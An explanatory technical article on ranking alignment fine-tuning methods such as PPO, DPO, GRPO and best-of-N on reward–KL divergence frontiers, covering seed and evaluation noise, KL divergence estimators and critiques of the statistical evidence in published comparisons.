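# Ranking alignment fine-tuning methods on noisy reward–divergence frontiers

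## What is a reward–divergence frontier, and why compare alignment methods on one?

A reward–divergence frontier is a curve that researchers use to compare methods of alignment fine-tuning, the extra training that brings a language model's responses closer to what people want. The vertical axis is reward, the average score that an automatic scorer gives the model's responses. The horizontal axis is divergence, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from its behaviour before fine-tuning. The frontier shows the highest reward a method reaches at each level of divergence, and researchers usually prefer the method with the higher curve. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes progress in the field as gaining more reward for a fixed amount of divergence.

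Both coordinates, reward and divergence, are estimates. Scoring the same model on different prompts moves its point a little, and retraining it with the same settings moves the point again, sometimes further. Economists have worked for decades on a similar problem, and few alignment studies have used their tools. They estimate the most that firms could produce from given inputs, using only noisy records of what firms did produce.

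### The two axes

A policy π is a model that, given a prompt x, assigns a probability to every possible response y. The reference policy, π₀, is the model before alignment fine-tuning. It has usually been trained to follow instructions by imitating examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

Reward usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that it gives the preferred response the higher number. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a response with one unit more reward than the other wins about 73% of comparisons, and one with two units more wins about 88%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes neither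 the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so only differences in reward are meaningful. Because a reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, researchers call the score used in training the proxy reward, and reserve "gold reward" for a score that represents what people really want.

The measure of divergence is almost always the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [ log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ], over responses y that π itself generates

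One can estimate the divergence by sampling the tuned model's answers to a set of prompts and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If a tuned model gives only the kind of answer the reference policy gave one time in a thousand, and keeps the relative frequencies within that kind unchanged, its divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

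The divergence depends on the order of the two models. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the order above heavily penalises a tuned model for favouring responses that were improbable under the reference policy. The opposite order, KL(π₀ ‖ π), penalises a tuned model for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy often gave.

### The objective, and four methods

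Most alignment fine-tuning aims, at least on paper, at one quantity:

maximise over π: average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient λ, which many papers write as β, is the reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. Lowering λ lets the model move further from that policy to gain more reward. The problem has an exact solution, which sets the highest reward any method can reach at a given divergence. Nobody can train a large model to that solution directly, so the methods approximate it in different ways. Four of them recur in frontier comparisons.

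- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) has the model generate responses during training, scores them, and makes each one more or less likely according to whether it beat the prediction of a separate value network, with a limit on how much any one update can gain from changing a probability.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) works much like PPO but has no value network, and compares each response with others that the model gave to the same prompt.
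- **DPO** (direct preference optimization) trains on the human comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, and widens the gap in probability between preferred and rejected responses relative to the reference policy.
- **Best-of-N** changes no weights: the reference policy writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

DPO's inventors derived it from the objective above. Training against a reward model is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference policy does not already favour the rejected responses too strongly. A frontier comparison does not depend on whether this is correct, because it scores finished models regardless of the loss used to train them.

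A method can be plotted even if it has no KL penalty, because one can still measure how far the model has moved. The same is true of best-of-N. Lambert reports that a KL penalty was still the most popular form of restraint in RLHF as of 2026, but that many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. Their training runs are longer, and their rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, are harder to exploit.

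### Why reward alone is a poor yardstick

Suppose one team reports a reward of 2.0 for its method and another reports 1.8 for a rival method. The first team may have the better method, or it may have chosen a smaller λ or trained for longer, in which case the second team could have reached 2.0 the same way. Comparing rewards at arbitrary settings largely compares the settings. Rafailov and colleagues note when introducing their own frontier that slightly more reward at much higher divergence is not necessarily an improvement.

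This matters because divergence has two drawbacks. First, a model far from the reference policy produces text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, so high scores may reflect the reward model's mistakes. Second, the model can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call forgetting.

The best evidence on forgetting is mixed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train three-billion-parameter language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. A model's KL divergence from the original, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much it forgot. In a toy image-classification problem, where they could train to convergence, a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models the figure was 71%, and they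 attributed the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. In the toy problem, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize KL caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that divergence from the original model mattered more than the type of algorithm.

This may not carry over to the frontier plot, because the study used the opposite order, KL(π₀ ‖ π). The two orders nearly agree for small changes to a model but can differ greatly for large ones.

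Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained vision-language models on a sequence of five recent and varied tasks, from medical questions to financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting after all. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent it and made the new tasks harder to learn. They attribute this to training measuring KL on prompts from the current task, while forgetting happens on prompts from earlier ones. They prove that the reward lost on an old task can be bounded in terms of divergence on that task's own prompts. Divergence on the new prompts can be used instead only when the two sets of prompts are close.

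So divergence, the horizontal axis, is a reasonable proxy for lost capability only when it is measured on prompts that resemble the uses one cares about. For example, low divergence on summarisation prompts is weak evidence that a model can still do arithmetic.

### From single models to a curve

One trained model gives one point, so to get a curve, researchers vary something that moves the model along the trade-off. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO with several values of β and PPO with several target levels of KL, and evaluated each model every 100 training steps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues plotted saved checkpoints for PPO and GRPO, and varied N from 1 to 10,000 for best-of-N. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step) and drew a frontier through the best of them, although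 their axes were performance on the new task and on old ones. The points these procedures produce differ in how much they share the luck of a single training run. If a run was lucky, ten checkpoints saved from it may all sit too high, a shared error that ten separate runs would not have.

Some invented numbers show how the curve comes about, and what can happen when there are several. Suppose three methods reach these rewards:

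| Divergence | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 nats | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 nats | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The objective is reward minus λ times the divergence in nats. For method A at λ = 0.3, it is 0.2 at 2 nats, −0.1 at 5 and −1.2 at 10, so the 2-nat point is the best of the three. At λ = 0.1, the values are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, so the 5-nat point is best. At λ = 0.05, the 10-nat point is best. Lowering λ moves the best point along the curve toward higher divergence.

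Method A's frontier is the highest reward it can reach at each divergence. The table gives only three points on this frontier, and anything between them is interpolation. If another training run of method A ended at 5 nats with a reward of 1.1, that point would lie 0.3 below the frontier, and the frontier would not change. The combined frontier of all methods is the highest reward any of them can reach at each divergence, which in this table is A's reward at 2 and 5 nats and B's at 10.

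A method dominates another if its frontier is nowhere lower and somewhere higher over a stated range of divergence. Between 2 and 10 nats, A dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other because their curves cross. If the points are joined by straight lines, B overtakes A at about 6.7 nats. A claim of dominance applies only to its stated range. If the experimenter had stopped at 5 nats, A would have appeared to dominate B as well.

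### Runs, seeds and error bars

So far we have treated the numbers in the table as exact, but each comes from one or more runs. A run is one training of one configuration (a method with all its settings fixed) with one seed. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, which determines things like the order of the training examples and which responses the model samples. Changing only the seed produces a different model with a different reward and divergence, so its point moves sideways as well as up or down.

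Suppose five runs of method B near 10 nats earn rewards of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Their mean is 2.0, and their standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run from the mean, is about 0.16. The standard error is the typical distance of the *mean* from the true mean, the value that infinitely many runs would give. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.07. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true mean in 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment. With only five runs, the usual procedure gives about 1.8 to 2.2. Method A's reward at 10 nats was 1.8, and if that comes from a single run, B's lead at the right-hand end of the table is uncertain.

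Evaluation also adds noise, because a finished model is scored on a limited number of prompts and responses. Lambert notes that further tests of the same model reduce this evaluation noise. They don't reduce seed noise, which consists of real differences between models trained with the same configuration. Lambert advises developers to train several seeds of their best settings, because a developer who needs one good model can keep the lucky one. Someone comparing methods needs to know how a typical run turns out, so a lucky run is misleading.

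Real curves can lie too close together to rank. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a newer algorithm, KLQ, on summarisation and dialogue. It varies the KL coefficient to produce a spread of models and draws smoothed curves through the results. The curves are very similar, and the paper reports that the differences "mostly appear to be due to noise".

### Three meanings of "better"

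Even without noise, "which method is better?" is not specific enough to answer. A developer who will accept at most 5 nats of divergence wants to know which method earns the higher reward there. In the invented table, that is A, by 0.1. What happens at 10 nats is irrelevant to this developer, so the data only have to establish the difference at 5 nats.

Someone choosing a default method for users with different budgets may care more about average reward over a range of budgets. Again using straight lines between the points, A leads B by about 0.04 on average between 2 and 10 nats, but B leads by 0.05 between 5 and 10 nats. Because the result depends on the range and how it is weighted, evaluators need to choose both before seeing the results. Averaging also reduces noise, since independent errors at different budgets partly cancel.

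The third question is whether one method dominates, meaning that it is better everywhere. Rafailov and colleagues claimed this for their own method, DPO, writing that its trade-off "strictly dominates" PPO's. If one method dominates, the developer does not have to choose a budget or weights. Dominance is also the hardest answer to support, because the gap between the two curves must keep the same sign across the whole range. Where the curves run close together, a single unlucky run can make them appear to cross or hide a real crossing.

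## What evidence have published frontier comparisons rested on?

A frontier plot can show dozens of points from very few training runs. To judge whether one curve lies above another, a reader needs to know how many separate runs each method had and how the experimenters chose among them. Published comparisons differ widely on both, and few measure how far a point would move if someone retrained the model.

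### Twenty-two runs and a claim of strict dominance

The claim that DPO strictly dominates PPO comes from one small task. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large, an early language model, on IMDb film reviews, then trained it to continue the first few words of a review in a positive tone. They used this task because its true reward, the score from an existing sentiment classifier, is known. To create the training preferences, the model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the researchers used the same classifier's scores to rank the six possible pairs per opening.

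The experiment had 22 training runs. DPO used four values of β, from 0.05 to 5, and PPO used four target levels of KL, from 3 to 12. Unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, also had four settings. Two further versions of PPO trained on the true reward instead of a learned reward model. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses has no comparable setting, so its runs used different random seeds.

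Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of seeds per setting, but the total of 22 runs allows few repeats. If all three versions of PPO used the four KL targets, each setting of DPO and PPO had a single run, because five methods with four settings each account for 20 runs and supervised fine-tuning accounts for the other two.

The plot has many more than 22 points because it includes a checkpoint from every 100 training steps. Checkpoints from the same run share the same chance effects, so the independent evidence comparing DPO with PPO is four runs of each.

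The paper reports no confidence interval or significance test for this comparison. If the two methods were equally good and each DPO run were paired with a PPO run at a similar divergence, DPO would win all four pairs by chance one time in 16. Four wins would therefore be suggestive evidence that DPO does better on average in this task, but weaker evidence that it does better at every level of divergence, because each level has only about one run per method.

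A gap between frontiers could make up for the small number of runs if it were wide compared with how much each run's results would change with another seed. Rafailov and colleagues call DPO's frontier "by far the most efficient", but their experiment did not measure that variation for DPO or PPO.

DPO also beat the two versions of PPO that had access to the true reward. Those versions pursued the same objective with perfect information about the reward, so their shortfall must come from the training itself. One was off the shelf, and the experimenters improved the other by normalising rewards and tuning it further. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to PPO and how much to these particular implementations, and extra seeds would not settle this.

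For summarisation and dialogue, where the true reward is unknown, the paper reports win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a frontier. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). That comparison did not take divergence into account, so the evidence for dominance covers only one task and one small model.

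### What a point on the curve stands for

Some curves come from a single setting. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) address a weakness of ordinary RLHF. The reward model scores only the finished response, so training gets little guidance about which words contributed to the score. Their method, attention-based credit (ABC), divides the score among the response's tokens (words or pieces of words) according to the weight each received in the reward model's final attention layer. They prove that if training still gives some weight to the original reward, a policy that is optimal for the redistributed reward is also optimal for the original one. In principle, ABC and ordinary PPO therefore have the same best frontier, and any gap between them reflects how well training approaches it.

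Chan and colleagues trained ABC and ordinary RLHF with the same KL penalty settings and plotted reward against KL over the course of training. They report that ABC earned more reward at almost every value of KL. The curve for ordinary RLHF was hook-shaped because its KL rose too far and then fell back as training settled.

A plot like this shows a training path, not a frontier of finished models. A point halfway along the path is a half-trained model, and a model trained to completion with a stronger penalty might reach the same divergence with more reward. If ordinary PPO performs poorly early in training and recovers later, its path will look poor even if its finished models are good. The plot is useful to someone who plans to stop training once divergence reaches a limit, but it is less informative about what each method can achieve by the end of training.

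The evidence on reward alone is better. On the film-review task, Chan and colleagues trained ten models per method. Average reward during training was 8.32 ± 0.16 (95% interval) for ABC and 7.21 ± 0.39 for ordinary RLHF. On summarisation, the averages were 9.18 ± 0.17 and 9.03 ± 0.13, so the intervals overlap. These intervals do not account for divergence, and Chan and colleagues do not give a number of runs when they discuss the frontier.

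Another of their experiments shows that which runs are compared can matter as much as how many. When they made the model write longer reviews, ordinary RLHF's average reward fell, mostly because more of its runs failed outright. The runs that succeeded did about as well as those with short reviews. A frontier drawn through average runs would therefore show a much larger advantage for ABC than one drawn through the best runs.

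*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares KLQ with PPO by plotting each finished one-billion-parameter model as a point and smoothing across neighbouring points, which averages out some of the seed noise. The paper attributes the remaining differences to noise, partly because the curves do not rise steadily. This check is sensible, since allowing a model more divergence cannot lower the highest achievable proxy reward. A dip therefore reflects either noise or a run that fell short of the frontier.

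The comparison between KLQ and PPO is still a judgement from the shape of the curves. Each run took about five hours on four high-end processors, and the experimenters say this limited how many repeats they could do. Without more repeats, noise could easily mask a small real difference, so the result does not show that the two methods are equal.

The same paper also used GPT-4o mini to choose between the two methods' responses. It chose KLQ's more often at every penalty tested, on both datasets. But each comparison used only 32 prompts, with the responses shown in both orders, and the paper reports 80% intervals rather than the usual 95%. With 32 independent prompts and a win rate near one half, an 80% interval is about ±11 percentage points and a 95% interval about ±17. The comparisons also used the same prompts at every penalty, so agreement across penalties is weaker evidence than it would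 be with different prompts for each.

In some comparisons, the problem is the horizontal axis. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) introduces DAR, a method that penalises divergence from both the initial model and the current model as it stood before the latest update. The paper varies β on three datasets and reports that DAR "consistently dominates the Pareto frontier", the set of points that no other point beats on both axes.

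For DAR, however, the horizontal coordinate is a weighted mix of the two divergences rather than the usual divergence from the initial model alone. A model is normally much closer to its own recent version than to its starting point, so the mix is probably the smaller number. That would move DAR's points to the left and make its frontier look higher than it is. Measuring every model's divergence from the same reference policy would remove this bias, but averaging over more seeds would not.

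### A significance test on the front

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested the frontier comparison statistically. They compared the standard Monte Carlo estimator of the KL penalty's gradient with a Rao–Blackwellized version that has less random error. The training algorithm uses this gradient to change the model's weights to reduce divergence. They used the same algorithm and the same task for both estimators, training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews.

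Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimator, using KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, and then found the Pareto front of all the models together. They report that 76% of the points on this front came from the new estimator, rising to 95% among models with a KL below 5. They also report that both results were statistically significant in a permutation test.

Such a test usually leaves all 36 points where they are, so the front does not change, and shuffles the labels showing which estimator produced each model. If the choice of estimator made no difference, every shuffle would be as likely as the real labeling. For each of thousands of shuffles, the test computes the share of the front that carries the new estimator's label. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which that share is at least as high as the real one.

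The result depends heavily on how many points are on the front. The table below is a calculation for 36 models, 18 per method, and is not taken from the paper. In every row, one method accounts for three quarters of the points on the front.

| Points on the front | Points from one method | Chance of at least this many under shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 30% |
| 8 | 6 | 11% |
| 12 | 9 | 4% |
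| 16 | 12 | 0.9% |

A share of about 76% could therefore be strong evidence or almost none.

If each point is a separately trained model, a significant result is good evidence that the estimator affects the reward and divergence that models reach. The test then accounts for seed noise, because each model has its own and the shuffling treats it as part of the ordinary variation.

The new estimator supplied 76% of the points on the joint front. The standard estimator supplied the rest, so it had the best observed model at some levels of divergence, and the new estimator's observed frontier was not higher everywhere. The 76% share also does not measure the size of the new estimator's advantage, since a model that leads by 0.01 units of reward counts as much as one that leads by a full unit.

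The share also depends on how the models are spread along the divergence axis. The model with the lowest divergence is always on the front, however poor its reward, because no other model beats it on divergence. A method that produces many low-divergence models can therefore place models on the front with little competition. Amini and colleagues say that the new estimator is better at keeping KL low, which may explain part of the 95%. In that case, the permutation test would correctly find a difference between the estimators, but the difference need not be higher reward at equal divergence. Amini and colleagues also give no reason for the cut-off of 5. If they chose it after seeing the plot, the evidence below 5 is weaker than its p-value suggests.

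The 76% is also hard to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of points on the front that came from the new estimator. The figure caption says that models trained with that estimator "appear on the Pareto front 76% of the time", which sounds like the share of those models that reached the front. These shares can be very different. If 18 models were trained with the new estimator and nine of them were among ten points on the front, the first share would be 90% and the second 50%.

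Neither reading fits a simple count of 36 models. On the caption's reading, 76% of 18 models is 13.7, which is not a whole number. On the text's reading, a 95% share below a KL of 5 requires a front of 19 points in that range, 18 of them from the new estimator. All 18 would also be on the full front, because only a model with lower divergence could beat them. But 18 points are 78% of a front of 23 and 75% of a front of 24, so no front size gives 76%. The percentages may come from counting several checkpoints per model or from averaging over repeated evaluations. If they come from checkpoints, a test that treated those as independent models would overstate the significance.

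A separate experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. Amini and colleagues repeated training five times with each estimator and plotted the mean and standard deviation of reward and KL. Both varied widely between runs with the standard estimator, while the new one gave consistently high reward at a reasonable KL. This supports the claim that the new estimator makes training more reliable, which a developer may value more than a slightly higher frontier. It also makes the front result a little more convincing, because a front includes only the best models, so variability tends to help a method reach it, yet the standard estimator still had the smaller share.

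### A large benchmark without a divergence axis

Much larger experiments exist, but a large experiment does not necessarily compare frontiers. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. Each run started from a two-billion-parameter model and trained it on either summarisation or helpful, harmless dialogue. The summarisation runs used either a reward model or a rule-based score, which makes three combinations of task and reward.

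For each algorithm, the sweep covered three values each of the learning rate, the KL penalty weight and one algorithm-specific setting, giving 27 configurations per algorithm and combination, or 1,377 in all. The main text does not explain the remaining runs or report any spread across seeds. Some runs probably tested extra configurations, since the table of best settings includes a learning rate outside the stated grid.

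Spangher and colleagues first filtered the runs by reward and by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. They then compared the best model from each algorithm with the supervised model it started from, using 200 prompts and a larger language model as the judge. REINFORCE with a baseline (a simpler relative of PPO), DPO, IPO (a variant of DPO), and best-of-N cloning were consistently among the best. Best-of-N cloning trains a model to imitate the responses that best-of-N selects, so it changes the model's weights, unlike plain best-of-N.

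This comparison did not use divergence as an axis. KL appears in the main text only as a penalty weight, which differed between the best runs. For summarisation with the reward model, the weight was 0.3 for DPO and 0.05 for REINFORCE with a baseline. The best runs may therefore have ended up at quite different distances from the reference policy. The benchmark helps a developer who wants a good model regardless of its divergence, but it cannot show which algorithm achieves more reward at a given divergence.

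The win rates are also less precise than the number of runs suggests. Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge was right about 70% of the time, which makes differences look smaller. If the judge misjudges wins and losses at the same rate, a true win rate of 60% appears as 54%, because it records 70% of the wins correctly and counts 30% of the losses as wins.

With 200 prompts, an observed win rate near one half has a 95% margin of about ±7 percentage points. The experimenters chose 200 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an algorithm and the supervised model. Comparing two algorithms is harder because both win rates are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the observed difference has a margin of about ±10 points. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, the true win rates would have to be about 25 points apart for the observed difference to exceed that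 margin.

Consistent results across tasks give some support to the broad group of leaders, and less to any exact order within it. But the 25-point figure covers only evaluation noise, and seed noise would widen it.

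## How precisely can one model's reward and divergence be measured?

Once training ends, a model's weights are fixed, and so are its true reward and its true KL divergence from the reference policy. Each is an average over all the prompts people might send and all the responses the model might give. Any evaluation samples only some of these, so both measurements contain evaluation noise. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, notes that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Evaluation noise is easier to handle than seed noise because a single evaluation is enough to estimate it.

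### The error in the reward

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. If the model answers each of n prompts once, the standard error of its average reward is the standard deviation of the n scores divided by √n, just as it was for runs. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.04, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.08 on either side of the average.

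Collecting more responses to the same prompts is usually easier than finding new prompts, but several responses to one prompt are not independent observations. If the reward model gives low scores to almost any answer to a particular prompt, ten responses to it will all score low, and together they are little more informative than one. Miller therefore splits the variance into two parts:

variance of the average reward = (V_prompt + V_response / K) / n

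V_prompt is the variance between prompts' average scores, V_response is the variance among responses to the same prompt, and K is the number of responses per prompt. Raising K shrinks only the V_response term.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.32 between prompts and 0.24 among responses to the same prompt, which combine to 0.4. For 100 prompts, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Responses per prompt | Correct standard error | Standard error if all responses count as independent |
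|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.033 | 0.010 |

The right-hand column treats 1,600 responses to 100 prompts as if they answered 1,600 different prompts, which understates the error by a factor of three. Averaging the responses to each prompt first, then applying the simple formula to the 100 averages, avoids this. In this example, going beyond four responses per prompt barely reduces the error, while doubling the number of prompts would cut it by 29%.

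Prompts can also come in related groups. Miller's largest correction was for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise. A model sampled at a lower temperature is a different policy, with its own reward and divergence. Lowering the temperature can also increase the variance between questions. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in each answer but triples that variance.

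### Three estimators of KL divergence

Evaluators estimate the KL divergence between two language models from responses that the tuned model generates, because computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response, which is infeasible.

**Plain Monte Carlo** averages the log-ratio, ℓ = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), over the sampled responses. It is unbiased, so its errors average to zero over many repetitions. But ℓ is negative whenever the reference policy gave the response a higher probability than the tuned model did, so an average of a few responses can be negative even though the true divergence cannot. The problem is worst when the models are close. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, tested the method on two normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005 nats, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was 20 times the true value.

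**Schulman's estimator** adds a correction known as a control variate, a quantity whose average is known in advance. Let w be the inverse ratio, π₀(y|x) / π(y|x). Over the tuned model's own responses, w averages exactly 1, provided that the tuned model can produce everything the reference policy can. Adding a multiple of w − 1 therefore leaves the expected result unchanged:

ℓ + α(w − 1)

When ℓ is too low, w is high, so the two errors partly cancel. Schulman set the weight α to 1, which also guarantees that the result is never negative, because log w never exceeds w − 1. In the test at 0.005 nats, the standard deviation fell from 20 times the true value to 1.42 times. At 0.5 nats, it fell only from 2 times to 1.7 times.

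**The Rao–Blackwellized estimator** uses more of the models' output. At each position in a response, both models give a probability to every token v in the vocabulary, and plain Monte Carlo uses only the probability of the token that the model happened to pick. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position t, then adds up the positions:

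Σₜ Σᵥ π(v | x, y₍<t₎) · log [ π(v | x, y₍<t₎) / π₀(v | x, y₍<t₎) ]

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before position t. Suppose the next word can only be "great" or "dull", with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under the tuned model and 0.5 each under the reference policy. Plain Monte Carlo gives 0.47 when the model picks "great" and −0.92 when it picks "dull". The Rao–Blackwellized estimator gives their weighted average, 0.19, in both cases. This removes the noise from sampling the word at each position, but the estimate still depends on which earlier words were sampled.

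Adding up the divergences at each position is valid because the divergence between whole responses equals the sum of the expected next-token divergences, a standard identity that *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states as a lemma. Amini and colleagues prove that the Rao–Blackwellized estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never larger than plain Monte Carlo's. The estimate is also never negative, because no position contributes less than zero.

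### How the estimators performed

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model they had tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. They used 512 review openings of two to eight tokens as prompts and generated 4,000 responses to each. They then computed each estimate repeatedly from 1, 5 or 10 responses per prompt. The table shows the average estimate in nats and its standard deviation across repetitions.

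| Estimator | 1 response | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's, weight 1 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate, best weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator needs about half as many responses as plain Monte Carlo for the same precision. Schulman's estimator was about 16 times noisier than plain Monte Carlo and its average estimate was too low, although it had looked strictly better in the tests on normal distributions.

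It fails because w has extreme values. The tuned model rarely writes a negative review, but the reference policy often does, so w is very large for the few negative reviews that appear. For most other responses w is close to zero, and its average reaches 1 only because of the rare large values.

Schulman's example shows how quickly this gets worse. If ℓ is normally distributed with mean D, its variance must be 2D for w to average 1. The variance of Schulman's estimator is then e²ᴰ − 1 − 2D, which reproduces the figures from both of Schulman's tests. It exceeds plain Monte Carlo's variance once the divergence passes about 0.63 nats. At 6.76 nats, the standard deviation for a single response would be about 860 nats, against 3.7 for plain Monte Carlo. Dividing 3.7 by the square root of 512 gives 0.16, which matches the spread Amini and colleagues measured for plain Monte Carlo, so the normal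 approximation seems to describe ordinary responses well.

A sample that misses the rare responses underestimates the divergence by up to one nat, because w − 1 is then close to −1 for every sampled response. The reported 6.28 implies that w averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the low figure to numerical instability in computing w, but a sample with too few rare responses would have the same effect. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another takes roughly e^D samples, where D is the divergence between them. Here D is KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse of the divergence on the axis, so even 4,000 responses are too few for a prompt where D exceeds about 8.3 nats.

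These results apply to w computed for a whole response. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports similar instability when training with whole-response ratios. Many training libraries instead apply Schulman's formula to each token and add the results, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The ratio for one token is usually much less extreme. If 6.76 nats were spread evenly over 50 independent tokens, the normal approximation would give a standard deviation of about 1.4 nats per response, which is lower than with plain Monte Carlo. A paper that reports using "Schulman's estimator", or "k3" for short, therefore needs to say whether it applied the formula to each token or to the whole response.

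Sampling settings can also bias the divergence estimate. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that the token version is unbiased only if the tokens were drawn from the distribution being scored. An evaluator who samples only from the most probable tokens but scores the responses with the full distribution breaks this condition.

The main drawback of the Rao–Blackwellized estimator is its memory use. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) consider that probabilities for the full vocabulary take too much memory to store during training, so they compute the exact divergence for the k most probable tokens and sample one token to represent the rest. They show that this estimator is unbiased for every k. Memory is less of a problem when evaluating a finished model, because the evaluator can discard each position's probabilities after computing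 the divergence there.

The ± values above don't include variation between prompts, because Amini and colleagues used the same 512 prompts throughout. If the true divergence varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error for a fresh sample of 512 prompts, with one response each, would be 0.21 nats for plain Monte Carlo and 0.17 for the Rao–Blackwellized estimator. As with reward, a better estimator reduces the error from sampling responses, but reducing the error from sampling prompts requires more prompts.

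### Whole responses or single tokens?

The divergence in the training objective is sequence-level: it covers the whole response. Some researchers instead report per-token KL, which divides by the number of tokens. The choice can reverse the order of two models on the horizontal axis:

| | Average length | KL per token | KL per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 tokens | 0.10 nats | 5 nats |
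| Model B | 200 tokens | 0.05 nats | 10 nats |

Model B is twice as far from the reference policy per response but half as far per token. This can easily happen because alignment fine-tuning often changes how much a model writes. A method that encourages long answers would appear to diverge less on a per-token axis than on a sequence-level axis.

Per-token KL is also ambiguous, because it can be averaged over responses or over tokens. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a divergence of 2 nats, and another has 190 tokens and 3.8 nats. Averaging the two per-token figures, 0.2 and 0.02, gives 0.11, while dividing the total divergence by the total number of tokens gives 0.029.

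Sequence-level KL also depends on response length. Each position adds a non-negative amount to the expected total, so cutting responses off at 50 tokens instead of 200 can lower the true divergence but cannot raise it. The horizontal axes in two papers with different length limits therefore measure different quantities, even if both are labeled "KL".

Sequence-level KL is the better default for a frontier plot because it matches the objective that defines the trade-off. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) plots reward against it, and *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) sums the divergence over every token of the response. Reporting the average response length would let readers convert between sequence-level and per-token KL.

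Training papers also use "token-level KL" in a different sense. Zhang and Ba use it to mean a penalty on each token for only that token's divergence, whereas a sequence-level penalty also counts the divergence of all later tokens. They found the token-level penalty better for training models on long reasoning problems, but one can still place the finished models on a sequence-level axis.

For best-of-N, researchers often use a formula instead of measuring divergence. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) plots best-of-N at log N − (N − 1)/N, an upper bound on its divergence that does not depend on response length. For N = 16, the bound is 1.8 nats. The paper also studies a blockwise version, which picks the best of N continuations every few tokens. For this version, it multiplies the bound by the number of blocks, which gives 14.7 nats for a response with eight blocks at N = 16.

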